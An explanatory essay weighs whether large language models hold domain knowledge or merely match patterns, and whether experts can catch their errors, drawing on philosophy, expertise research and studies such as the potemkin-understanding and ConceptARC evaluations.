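# Do large language models have domain knowledge or only match patterns, and what does the answer mean for expert review?

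## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People now use them for work that normally takes years of professional training, such as suggesting a diagnosis, drafting a contract or deriving a formula in physics. People disagree about whether the models apply knowledge of medicine, law or physics to that work, or only reproduce the way doctors, lawyers and physicists write. The answer affects how far an organisation can rely on an expert to find the errors in a model's output.

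A popular and reassuring answer is that an AI system knows nothing about any field and has only picked up patterns in text, so a real expert will soon catch its mistakes. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, makes much of this case in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026). He compares language models to a doctor who has never encountered a body but has read millions of patient reports and learned from them how a diagnosis typically "sounds". He argues that the models need human oversight because they have the text but no access to the world it describes. Other sceptics still use the 2021 phrase "stochastic parrots", as Pieraccini notes in *The AI Illusion* (2026). A milder version of the claim, made in the Northeastern University blog post *Depth Over Breadth* (2026), is that the knowledge that matters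 most in specialised work almost never appears in public training data.

Quattrociocchi does not promise that the human overseers will succeed. Stein comes closer in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay whose by-line also credits three AI tools. He writes that experts "retain the underlying skills needed to detect errors" and that many everyday users do not, but he also warns that experts check less as a system proves reliable. In November 2026, a widely shared post on X announced that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had identified 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) replied that many of these were the AI's own errors and that human experts spotted them quickly. Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at a few of the items that concerned papers he knew. The first item on the list faulted a paper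 for saying that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous but backed by evidence, and he pointed out that the AI's correction relied on a calibration that specialists generally avoid. An outsider would probably have missed that. But Torrey checked only a few items and had reason to doubt them before he began, so his check does not show how many errors he would have missed in a report he trusted.

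The popular answer runs together three claims that need separate evidence:

- Language models have no domain knowledge, meaning the facts, concepts, principles and practical judgement of a particular field.
- They only match patterns, meaning that they produce an answer from its resemblance to earlier cases and not from a general rule or a model of the situation.
- Experts therefore catch their errors faster.

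None of these follows from the one before it. To see why, it helps to know how a model comes by its answers.

### How a language model is trained and used

Developers train a language model on a vast collection of text, which they cut into tokens (words or fragments of words). Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, describes this as estimating "the conditional distribution of the next token given prior context". The model's first guesses are useless. Training then adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log P(next token | the tokens before it) over the whole collection.

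Nobody marks the sentences as true or false at this stage. In Nautilus' *AI Made Me Look Foolish. Then I Learned* (2026), the astrophysicist Paul Sutter explains that the answers are still so often right because people write more true statements than false ones, so a true continuation is usually the better prediction. If that is the full explanation, models should make more mistakes where a fact is rare in print or the common opinion is wrong, and both are common in specialist fields. But the training goal does not determine how a model meets it. A model could predict the end of a sentence about a drug because it has seen very similar sentences or because it has stored what the drug does.

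After this stage, a model only continues text. Developers train it further on examples of tasks done well, and then on people's preferences, by showing people different answers and adjusting the model towards the ones they like. Sutter observes that people like clear, organised and direct answers, which partly explains why a wrong answer can read so confidently. Since about 2024, developers have also added much trial-and-error training on problems whose answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and programming. This training rewards a correct result even if the model reached it in a way that resembles nothing a person wrote, so "patterns in text" only loosely describes what the models learn from. Models trained this way usually write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token, so it can use earlier results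 in later steps.

A trained model's parameters normally stay fixed when it answers a question, but the prompt varies. The prompt includes the question, the earlier conversation, any documents the user attaches, and results from tools such as a web search or a database. An answer can therefore draw on knowledge in the parameters, as in a closed-book exam, or in the prompt, as in an open-book exam. *LLMs4All* warns that general-purpose models may do poorly in specialised fields because they lack domain knowledge. A hospital can partly address this by connecting such a model to its own drug database, which adds information to the prompt but leaves the parameters unchanged.

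The two sources can also conflict. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation in quantum field theory using only text prompts. He reports in *Vibe physics* (2026) that the model kept reverting to the textbook conventions it had learned in training, even though the prompt contained the non-standard ones he wanted and he had made the model write them down.

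### One wrong answer and its possible causes

Suppose a doctor asks a model whether a patient taking simvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, can safely add the antibiotic clarithromycin, and the model's answer is yes. That answer is dangerous because clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4, the enzyme that breaks down simvastatin. Simvastatin then builds up in the blood and can cause severe muscle damage.

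The model's parameters may not contain the fact that clarithromycin blocks the enzyme. In that case the model will fail however the doctor words the question, and attaching the drug's official label should correct the answer. Alternatively, the parameters may contain the fact but the model failed to recall it. The model would then name clarithromycin when asked which antibiotics block CYP3A4, but not use that fact when answering about this patient. Rewording the question, or instructing the model to work through each drug's metabolism first, might be enough to correct the answer.

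The model might also have every fact it needs and misapply the rule. It might state that clarithromycin blocks the enzyme and then conclude that simvastatin's effect will be weaker, when it will be stronger. Or it might give the answer that is right for azithromycin, a close chemical relative that barely affects CYP3A4. The second error is pattern matching in the strict sense, because the model takes its answer from a similar case and ignores the one feature that makes this case different.

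Schwartz encountered a real error of this kind in Claude's draft. The central formula, on which all the later calculations depended, was wrong because the model had taken it from a different physical system without modifying it. When Schwartz told the model which part was wrong and asked it to derive that part from first principles, it did so, and the corrected formula worked. The model could evidently do the derivation, so missing knowledge is a poor explanation of the mistake.

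A pharmacist who reads the wrong answer "yes, this combination is safe" can't tell from it whether the model lacks the relevant fact or failed to recall it, but can correct the error either way. The cause matters a great deal for predicting the next error, though. A missing fact will produce the same mistake every time, whereas a failure of recall will come and go with the wording of the question, so a model that passes a spot check may still fail on the same drug when the question is reworded.

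### Knowing a fact, understanding a concept, having a skill

"Knowledge" covers several things, and a test of one can easily pass for a test of another.

Here, a model knows a fact if its parameters hold the fact in a form that can shape its answers. Correct answers across many wordings of a question, with no documents attached, are evidence that it does, while failure across all of them is evidence that it doesn't. A single answer is weak evidence either way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) develops this point from the distinction in cognitive science between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on one occasion. A child may fail a test because she misunderstands the question. Similarly, a model that cannot reply in the format a test requires may still assign a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one.

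Understanding a concept means being able to use it, which includes drawing consequences from it, telling cases from non-cases, and reaching the same verdict when irrelevant details change. A model that understands enzyme inhibition should get the right answer for an invented drug, given only a description of how the body breaks it down. If a model can recite the definition but fails to apply it, that is evidence against understanding. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives one example, in which GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to follow it. Another warning sign is a sharp fall in performance on unfamiliar material. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) says such a fall suggests powerful pattern recognition.

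Researchers can now also examine models' internal structures directly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether models rely on superficial statistics or form internal structures comparable to those behind human understanding. Neither behavioural nor internal evidence will persuade someone who holds, as Quattrociocchi seems to, that judgement requires contact with the world itself. By that definition, his well-read doctor lacks understanding even if every diagnosis is correct. The definition is respectable, but it no longer predicts how often the diagnoses will be wrong.

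Practical skill is the ability to do a whole piece of work to a professional standard. For the pharmacist, it includes asking about medicines missing from the chart, choosing a different antibiotic, and judging when to telephone the prescriber. If professionals accept finished work without knowing who made it, that is evidence of skill. If a model earns high examination marks but produces faulty work, that is evidence that it has knowledge without practical skill. Schwartz saw something close to this. Claude could not identify which checks to run on its own results, including checks that are standard in the field. Once he named one, Claude needed no further explanation and finished it in about five minutes, while a student who did not know how to do it might have needed two weeks.

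### Why no part of the claim yields the next

A model that lacks domain knowledge is not necessarily limited to matching patterns. For example, a model whose parameters hold no pharmacology might still work out how two drugs interact by applying a general rule to the text of their labels.

Pattern matching doesn't imply a lack of knowledge either, though people more often argue that it does. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) reports a test in which 142 people and 46 language models read short everyday scenarios and chose between two completions. If soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, the soup gets warmer, and both people and models answered correctly. If the soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove, it gets colder, and both often answered incorrectly. People averaged 71 per cent over the whole test. The paper also cites an earlier finding that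 people who can correctly state what makes a number even will often call 798 odd. Nobody concludes that these people have no knowledge of even numbers. Sensitivity to irrelevant detail, the usual evidence for "mere" pattern matching, can therefore coexist with knowledge. The comparison between people and models is limited, because the strongest models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 at 90 per cent and GPT-5.2 at 87, scored higher than the human participants and resembled them less in their pattern of errors.

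The weakest step in the claim is the inference that experts will quickly detect a model's errors because it only matches patterns. An answer produced by its resemblance to correct answers will tend to look correct. Schwartz, a specialist in the field, had picked a calculation he was confident he could do himself. He still did not notice at first that his central formula was wrong, because it looked good and natural, and he then needed hours to verify that it was the problem. Sutter spent weeks with AI coding agents rewriting an algorithm he had invented, felt no doubt, and presented the result to his collaborators. Ten minutes into the talk, one of them asked how the code handled the edges of a survey. That part was wrong, along with everything that depended on it. Sutter and his collaborator were both experts, so expertise alone does not explain why one missed the error for weeks and the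 other caught it in minutes. Sutter thinks a couple of hours of the testing he was trained to do would have found it.

### Faster than what?

"Experts catch the errors faster" leaves out the comparison, and people who agree with the sentence may have quite different comparisons in mind.

Often they mean that experts find errors faster than people outside the field do. The evaluator Julian King, in *AI and the Gell-Mann amnesia effect* (2025), finds faults in AI drafts easy to spot in his own field, but admits that he took a chatbot's advice on flour for fish batter at face value. Few would dispute this version of the claim, but it can be true even when expert review is poor. If an expert finds half the errors and a layperson finds a tenth, the expert does much better but still misses half. To test the claim, researchers could give both groups the same faulty work and count the errors each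 group finds and misses.

A more demanding version of the claim compares AI errors with human ones. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that our methods for catching mistakes were developed for the ones people make. Someone who is bad at calculus tends to get several calculus questions wrong and to admit ignorance on others, which tells a reviewer where to look. Language models, they wrote in January 2025, scatter their errors across topics and give no such signal. Anyone would catch their example, a model proposing that cabbages eat goats, but the errors that Schwartz and Sutter missed were plausible and technical, and the lack of a signal puts reviewers at a real disadvantage with errors like these. The newsletter writer rlsutter, in *Domain expertise doesn't save you from bad AI output*, grants that experts catch more than novices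 do but suspects that they also rely on pattern matching, learned from the drafts of human colleagues. To test this version, reviewers would have to look for human and AI errors of equal difficulty without knowing the source of each.

Managers usually care about whether checking the AI's work takes less time than doing the work. Jarrahi (2026) argues in *What Happens to Domain Expertise as AI Expands Across Domains?* that AI has made knowledge work easier to produce but no easier to verify. AI can still save a lot of time overall. Schwartz estimates that his paper took two weeks, including all the checking, instead of the usual year. His project is therefore evidence that AI can save time, even though it is also evidence against the idea that experts detect errors quickly.

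In *Management as AI superpower*, published in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, bases the decision to give a task to AI on three quantities: the time H that the expert would need to do the task alone, the time C needed to request and evaluate the AI's version, and the probability p that this version is good enough. If the expert tries the AI once and does the task personally when it fails, the expected time is C + (1 − p)H, which saves time only when C is less than pH. For a one-hour task that takes half an hour to request and check, the AI has to succeed more than half the time to save the expert any time. This calculation assumes that the expert can always tell a good version from a bad one. If the expert spends that half hour on a bad version and approves it, the calculation still counts half an hour as saved.

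## Arguments from how models learn and from what expertise is

Some critics argue that language models cannot have domain knowledge because of how they learn, and that no testing is needed to show this. Others argue that human expertise includes things a model cannot acquire. If any of these arguments succeeds, a model could give any number of good answers and still lack domain knowledge, so it matters whether the premises are true.

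### Words without the world

The best-known argument is in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020). They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I between expressions and something outside language. Each pair (e, i) in M links an expression e to a communicative intent i, roughly what a speaker wants to achieve by using it. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. The argument's two premises are that a language model learns only from form, which for written language means strings of characters, and that form alone does not carry enough information to recover M. It follows that a language model cannot learn meaning, no matter how much text it processes.

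Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that knows no English but is brilliant at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that. Later, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has never connected the words "bear" or "stick" with real bears or sticks, so it can't help. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a 2019 model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

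The second premise is the doubtful one, because a training goal doesn't determine how a model achieves it. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) explains why a good predictor can't just store sequences. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10^50 possible ten-word sequences, far too many to tabulate. A neural network instead represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. This lets it assign probabilities to sentences that weren't in its training data. Those numbers may reflect facts as well as phrasing.

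In 2020 the evidence on this point favoured the critics. BERT, a Google model from 2018, had scored surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. Researchers then added copies of the test items with one element negated, so that certain words no longer gave the answer away, and BERT's score fell to chance. But that finding is about one model on one test, and researchers could establish it only by running an experiment, not through the octopus thought experiment.

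Bender and Koller also limit their claim to systems trained only to predict strings. They imagine a model that has seen all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but has never seen what any program does when it runs. They say that asking this model for a program's output would be unfair, and that this is their point, because the training data lacks what the task requires. Trial-and-error training on programming problems now supplies that missing information. Training on images and tools that return measurements or search results add other links to the world. These links are uneven, though. A computer can check a program in seconds, but no training run includes observations of a patient's muscles after a bad combination of drugs.

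The argument's implications for mistakes are less clear than they look. Bender and Koller discuss translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages. They write that if such systems became accurate, it would follow that accurate translation does not require understanding. This protects the argument from being refuted by accurate translation, but it also means we can't infer from a system's lack of meaning how often its translations will be wrong. Elsewhere they predict that the octopus's replies will eventually diverge from those of someone who knows what the words refer to, which is a more useful claim because it could turn out false.

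Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, extended the criticism to models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They define a stochastic parrot as a system that stitches together bits of language from its training data according to how probably they combine, "without any reference to meaning". They say people still see sense in the text because readers automatically imagine an author with beliefs and intentions, even where there is none. They also say that the text cannot rest on any model of the world or of the reader's mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Here they infer what the model lacks from what its training data lacked. But a model might build some representation of the world because that helps it predict, and only measurements inside models can show whether it has.

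"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gives a reason to doubt expert review, though people quote it as a reason to rely on such review. Bender, Gebru and colleagues warn that fluent text makes automation bias more likely, meaning that people accept a machine's output without enough checking. They cite a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". A reader might have doubted the translation if its wording had been clumsy. Fluent wording removes that sign of unreliability, whether or not the system understands anything.

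### A machine that looks up its answers

In a much older argument, *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) claims that sensible answers are not enough for intelligence, which also depends on how the system produces them. He imagines programmers who write down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always responds sensibly. A machine stores the list, and when someone types a sentence, it finds a conversation that begins that way and types the next line. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

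A model like ChatGPT cannot be a lookup table like Block's machine, because the table would be far too large. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation might contain 100 of them. That gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe, while a model with a trillion parameters has only 10^12 numbers to work with. The size doesn't matter for Block's argument, which needs the machine only to be logically possible. He also allows that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own. He comes closest to a realistic worry when he remarks in passing that a much smaller store of conversations plus "a bag of tricks" might do as well as most people. A model might pass a medical examination in a similar way.

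Philosophers have not settled the matter. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, defends the opposite position, that thinking is a matter of how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, whatever mechanism connects them. Expert reviewers don't need to settle this dispute, because two systems that would answer every possible question alike would also make the same mistakes. The mechanism still matters to them as evidence, because a hospital tests only a few hundred questions and has to guess how the model will answer the rest. Success on those questions should carry over to other cases if the model applied a rule that covers them, but if it looked up stored answers, success is no evidence about questions whose answers aren't stored.

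### What experts learn from one another

Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent 45 years among physicists searching for gravitational waves, has a different reason for doubt. He once sent a small group of them a paper in which a university physics professor attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. One physicist praised the text, equations and figures, and added, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." The group still recognised it as fringe work and declined to study it. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, list eight reasons for that decision, among them that the physicists had never heard of the journal or the author and regarded attacks on relativity as long out of date.

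Collins and Thorne argue from this case that deciding which claims deserve attention takes tacit knowledge, which people use without having put it into words. Scientists acquire it as apprentices, mostly by talking within small, closed groups of specialists. Language models learn from written text and have no access to those conversations. Collins and Thorne conclude that the models lack the judgement new science needs, even if they do well on settled science that people have written down.

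The paper also describes how such knowledge gets into print. Early builders of one type of carbon dioxide laser who worked from circuit diagrams put the heavy capacitor on the bench and connected it to the electrode with a long lead, and their lasers failed. People who had spent time with a successful group mounted the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, which kept the lead short. They could do this without understanding why it mattered. The explanation, that a long lead has too much inductance, became common knowledge only later.

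How far a model lags therefore depends on how much of a field's know-how has been written down. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they did it. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a range of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. A follow-up project developed a course to teach new nurses the cues. A model trained on everything in print about newborns could have learned some of these cues only after the researchers had written them down.

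Tacit judgements also leave traces that a model could find. Five of the eight reasons for rejecting the fringe paper concern the standing of its journal and author, and a model with a search tool could look up much of that. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria in written sources, but they object that a statistical measure of relevance would reject every radical new idea along with the cranks. That is a fair worry, but the physicists ran the same risk, and one of them mentioned the danger of "missing an unknown Einstein".

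Collins and Thorne also make a testable claim. They argue that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people keep writing down the answers, and that models fail on kinds of question that nobody has discussed in print. Their experiment used the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three boxes, one holding a car and the other two holding goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat, and the contestant can double the chance of winning the car, from 1/3 to 2/3, by switching to the remaining box. In the new version, the players are among the few survivors of an apocalypse. In April 2025, all 20 systems on the panel advised switching. All ten people whose answers counted considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

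The contrast is striking, but the experiment exaggerates it. Collins and Thorne discarded four of the fourteen replies, two for giving no explanation and two for arguing about the original puzzle. These exclusions may have removed people who never thought of the goat. The question also doesn't say what the contestant wants, so "switch" is a reasonable answer for anyone who takes it as the familiar puzzle about winning a car. Two of the ten people who did think of the goat wrongly put the odds at 50:50.

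Collins and Thorne expect models to handle the apocalypse version within a year or two of publication, because people will have written about it. Such an improvement would fit their theory and better reasoning equally well. Testing models on unpublished variants would help distinguish the two explanations. If newer models do better on them than older ones did, discussion of those particular variants cannot be the cause.

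The broad claim that models fail as soon as a question is new is too strong, since Schwartz's calculation with Claude was new research. But the worst mistake in that calculation, the borrowed formula, fits a narrower idea from the same paper. Collins and Thorne use the term "overshadowing" for cases where a model follows a much-discussed example and overlooks the details of the question at hand. In one of their examples, someone asked GPT-4o about a dead cat that is put in a box with a nuclear isotope. The model gave a 50 per cent probability of finding the cat alive a day later, as if the question were about Schrödinger's cat.

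### Noticing one's own mistakes

*Generative Chatbots AIn't Experts* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024), by two psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, compares how people and chatbots learn a field. People learn the basics first, so it would be odd to meet a pianist who can play a sonata but not a chord. Chatbots learn which words and phrases go together, in no such order, and can miss the basics. The paper's example is ChatGPT in 2023, which could solve undergraduate mathematics problems but often failed at simple addition. A reviewer therefore can't treat a correct hard step in a chatbot's work as evidence that the easy steps are right, as they could with a person's work.

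Their other argument concerns metacognition, a person's awareness of their own thinking. When a routine task suddenly feels difficult, an expert senses that something is wrong and looks again. They argue that chatbots have no feelings, so they get no such warning and cannot notice their own errors as experts do. Cash and Oppenheimer support this with a study in which people and chatbots predicted the results of football games and awards shows and stated their confidence. The chatbots' confidence was at least as accurate as the people's. But in Pictionary, a drawing game, people judged their own performance more accurately after playing than before, whereas ChatGPT and Gemini judged theirs less accurately.

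That is what the theory predicts, though the people were paid online participants, not experts, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The premise that noticing an error requires a feeling is weak, because a low probability for the token a model produces could in principle serve as the same kind of warning. A model that writes out its steps can also go back over them. Researchers can measure whether such signals track real errors. Cash and Oppenheimer themselves thought that chatbots might soon monitor their own work without a prompt.

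If they are right about experts, reviewers who find mistakes because a passage feels wrong can miss mistakes that don't feel wrong, such as Schwartz's faulty formula.

### Experts recognise patterns too

Research on expertise gives little support to the idea that experts do something quite different from matching patterns, which people who say that a model "merely" matches patterns tend to assume. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, to a master, a good amateur and a beginner. After looking for five seconds, the master could put about 16 pieces back in the right place, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master had no advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

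So the master had learned to see familiar groups of pieces, which Chase and Simon call chunks, and did not have a better memory in general. If short-term memory holds about five items and each is a group of four or five pieces, a player can remember 20 pieces or more. The study had only three players, but its result for real games replicated earlier work by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot. The finding about random boards needed a small correction. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* describes a 1996 analysis of many studies, in which experts kept a slight advantage even on random boards, apparently because a few familiar groups turn up by chance.

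De Groot had also found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but better ones. According to Kahneman and Klein, Simon later defined intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory, and he and Chase estimated that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 of them. By that standard, the phrase "it only recognises patterns" describes a good part of what makes someone an expert.

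Experts also do not always use their patterns well. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements and then tried both on new cases. The formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician it was based on, because it weighted the same evidence consistently. Experts' confidence can also be misleading. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt he had come to know each one, but results from officer school showed that his assessments had almost no value.

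Kahneman and Klein conclude that an expert's intuition can be trusted when the field is predictable enough and the expert has had an adequate chance to learn its regularities. One can apply the same test to a model. A model can learn a great deal about programming, which has clear regularities and quick feedback, but hiring offers much less of either, to models and people alike.

The remaining difference between expertise and pattern matching is in what happens after recognition. The fire commanders whom Klein studied usually thought of a single course of action from experience. They then imagined carrying it out in the building in front of them, and changed or dropped it if it would not work. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, propose a similar division within the brain. In their account, the language areas extract a shallow meaning from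 the way people use words, and respond just as strongly to well-formed nonsense as to plausible sentences. Deeper understanding requires other areas, which build a model of the people, objects and places involved. The paper describes early models such as GPT-2 as the clearest cases of shallow understanding, and notes that researchers still disagree about how much meaning a system can get from language statistics alone.

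So the useful question is whether a model also checks a familiar answer against the case at hand. Cash and Oppenheimer suggest testing this with a game of chess in which the king can move two squares. They expect a human expert to adapt and a chatbot to struggle. A player who relies only on remembered positions would go wrong wherever the new rule changes the best move, while one who works out the consequences of moves would often cope.

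Not all the arguments can be tested this way. Block's leads to no prediction about any real model, and Bender and Koller's leads to one only if a lack of meaning must eventually cause failure in unfamiliar situations. If Collins and Thorne are right, models should do worse on a field's newest questions than on settled ones of equal difficulty, and the gap should be smaller in fields such as molecular biology, where they think procedures have become uniform enough for machines to contribute to research. If Cash and Oppenheimer are right, a model that has just finished a task should be a poor judge of how well it did.

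## Tests of whether models can use what they can state

Researchers can learn something about how a model reaches its answers by altering the questions, without looking inside the model. If the model applies a rule, its answer should change when a relevant detail changes, but not when an irrelevant one does. A model that relies on resemblance to earlier cases can fail either test. In the earlier question about simvastatin, replacing clarithromycin with azithromycin should change the answer, but changing the patient's name should not.

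Removing information from a test can be as informative as changing it. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* reviews a 2025 study in which Albaqshi and colleagues gave several models neurological cases from medical journals. Each case had a brain scan and a written description, which the researchers reworded so that a model couldn't recall the published text. Claude 3.5 got 76.8 per cent right and did better than two of the three human experts. Its score was the same without the scans. The model was evidently good at diagnosing from a description, but its score didn't show that it could read a scan.

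In another kind of test, a model has to define a concept and then use it. The best-known example is *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*.

### Why a definition is a good test for people

An examiner asks a student a few questions out of thousands and concludes that the student understands the subject. The paper argues that this works because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and every haiku they write wrong. A correct definition therefore rules out the usual misunderstandings.

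To make this precise, let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f: X → {0, 1} that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f*, is correct. F_h is the set of all the interpretations that people might have. A keystone set S ⊆ X is a minimal set of strings such that

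if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

Any person who gets everything in S right understands the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if its f matches f* on all of S but differs from it elsewhere. Any string x on which the two differ is called a potemkin, after the sham villages of Russian legend. An exam designed for people is therefore a valid test of models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways that people do.

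The earlier example used the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The keystone is the definition, which GPT-4o got right. It then wrote words that did not rhyme, which amounts to treating an invalid string as valid, so f(x) = 1 where f*(x) = 0. But when the researchers asked whether those words rhymed, it correctly answered that they didn't, which gives f(x) = 0.

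The paper's formula doesn't capture the importance of that last answer, because it assigns each string a single value and GPT-4o gave two. The model could tell that the words did not rhyme, so it had the knowledge it needed but failed to use it while writing. The formula also doesn't allow for slips, since one careless answer from a person or a model is enough to make f differ from f*.

### How often the models failed

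The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They judged 94.2 per cent of the models' definitions correct. The models then had to classify examples (such as whether a pair of words is a slant rhyme), generate examples that met extra conditions, and edit examples to make them fit the concept or stop fitting it.

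The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. It was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing. The classifying figure is higher only because the researchers doubled the error rate for that task so that 1 would stand for guessing, which gets half of yes-or-no questions wrong. The models misclassified about 27 per cent of the examples. The other two figures are plain error rates.

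Two further tests did not use human markers. In one, nine models wrote examples and counter-examples of the same 32 concepts and then, in a separate query, classified what they had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 per cent of the time. o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason step by step before answering, did so less than 2 per cent of the time.

The other test works for any subject. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice examination questions. If the answer is right, the model writes five related questions and answers them. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. It then grades all these answers, and every grade that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin. In the paper's example, Claude correctly answered that two people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question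 about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, answered "third cousins", and later rejected that answer. The mistake was in the grading, because those two people share great-great-grandparents and so are third cousins.

| Test | Rate given in the paper | Share of answers wrong or inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Generating examples | 0.40 | 40% |
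| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Classifying the model's own examples | 0.22 | 11% |
| Grading the model's own answers | 0.62 | 31% |

The paper calls the last figure a lower bound, because it leaves out cases where a model approves its own wrong answer. But the figure could also overstate misunderstanding, because it includes arithmetic slips and every failure to notice an error that the model had been told to make subtle, which even an expert can miss. The model o3-mini hardly ever contradicted itself about the 32 concepts but did so 33 per cent of the time here, so the two procedures probably measure different things.

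A bigger problem is that the researchers never gave the tasks to people. The paper's argument depends on the assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it, but it supports this only with selected examples of mistakes that no person would make. Some of the tasks are hard enough to cast doubt on that assumption. One requires a game with three moves for each player, no repeated numbers in the table of payoffs, and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where nobody can gain without someone else losing). An economics student could define Pareto optimality perfectly and still get this wrong at the first attempt. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, but each model was given at most nine.

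In a test on psychological biases, Claude 3.5 wrote examples that showed two given biases and avoided a third, and psychologists accepted all of them. Yet when it judged whether real posts from a Reddit forum showed a bias, it disagreed with the psychologists about 31 per cent of the time. A lack of the concept does not explain this pattern well. Competent people can differ on whether a stranger's complaint about her boyfriend shows "naive cynicism", and the researchers themselves settled such questions by a majority vote of three psychologists.

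Direct evidence also counts against the assumption about people. People who can say what makes a number even often call 798 odd, so a correct definition is not strictly a keystone, even for a concept that children learn.

Still, the paper's practical warning holds despite these objections. An examiner who expected nearly perfect use from the models' nearly perfect definitions would have been badly wrong. The researchers also tried a stricter entrance test that required a correct definition and several correct classifications, but performance on further examples improved only modestly.

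### Right answers from the wrong rule

The potemkin study tested no model newer than early 2025. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about somewhat later models (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4). They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models also had to put the rule into words, so the researchers could compare what a model stated with what it did.

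When given the grids as numbers, o3 solved up to 77 per cent of the puzzles, against 73 per cent for people. But about 27 per cent of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7 per cent for people. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent values, sort them and return the second smallest. That happens to fit every grid in the puzzle, but the values are arbitrary code numbers for the colours, so the rule would fail if the colours were numbered differently.

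When the models saw the grids as pictures, the result was reversed, and they stated the intended rule more often than they solved the puzzle. The best version of o3 stated the rule for 40.0 per cent of the puzzles but solved only 29.2 per cent. For Gemini the figures were 23.5 and 5.8 per cent. In many cases the models had grasped the idea but failed to produce the right grid, partly because they misjudged the size of the grid in the picture. Judging them only by their answers would therefore understate their grasp of the ideas.

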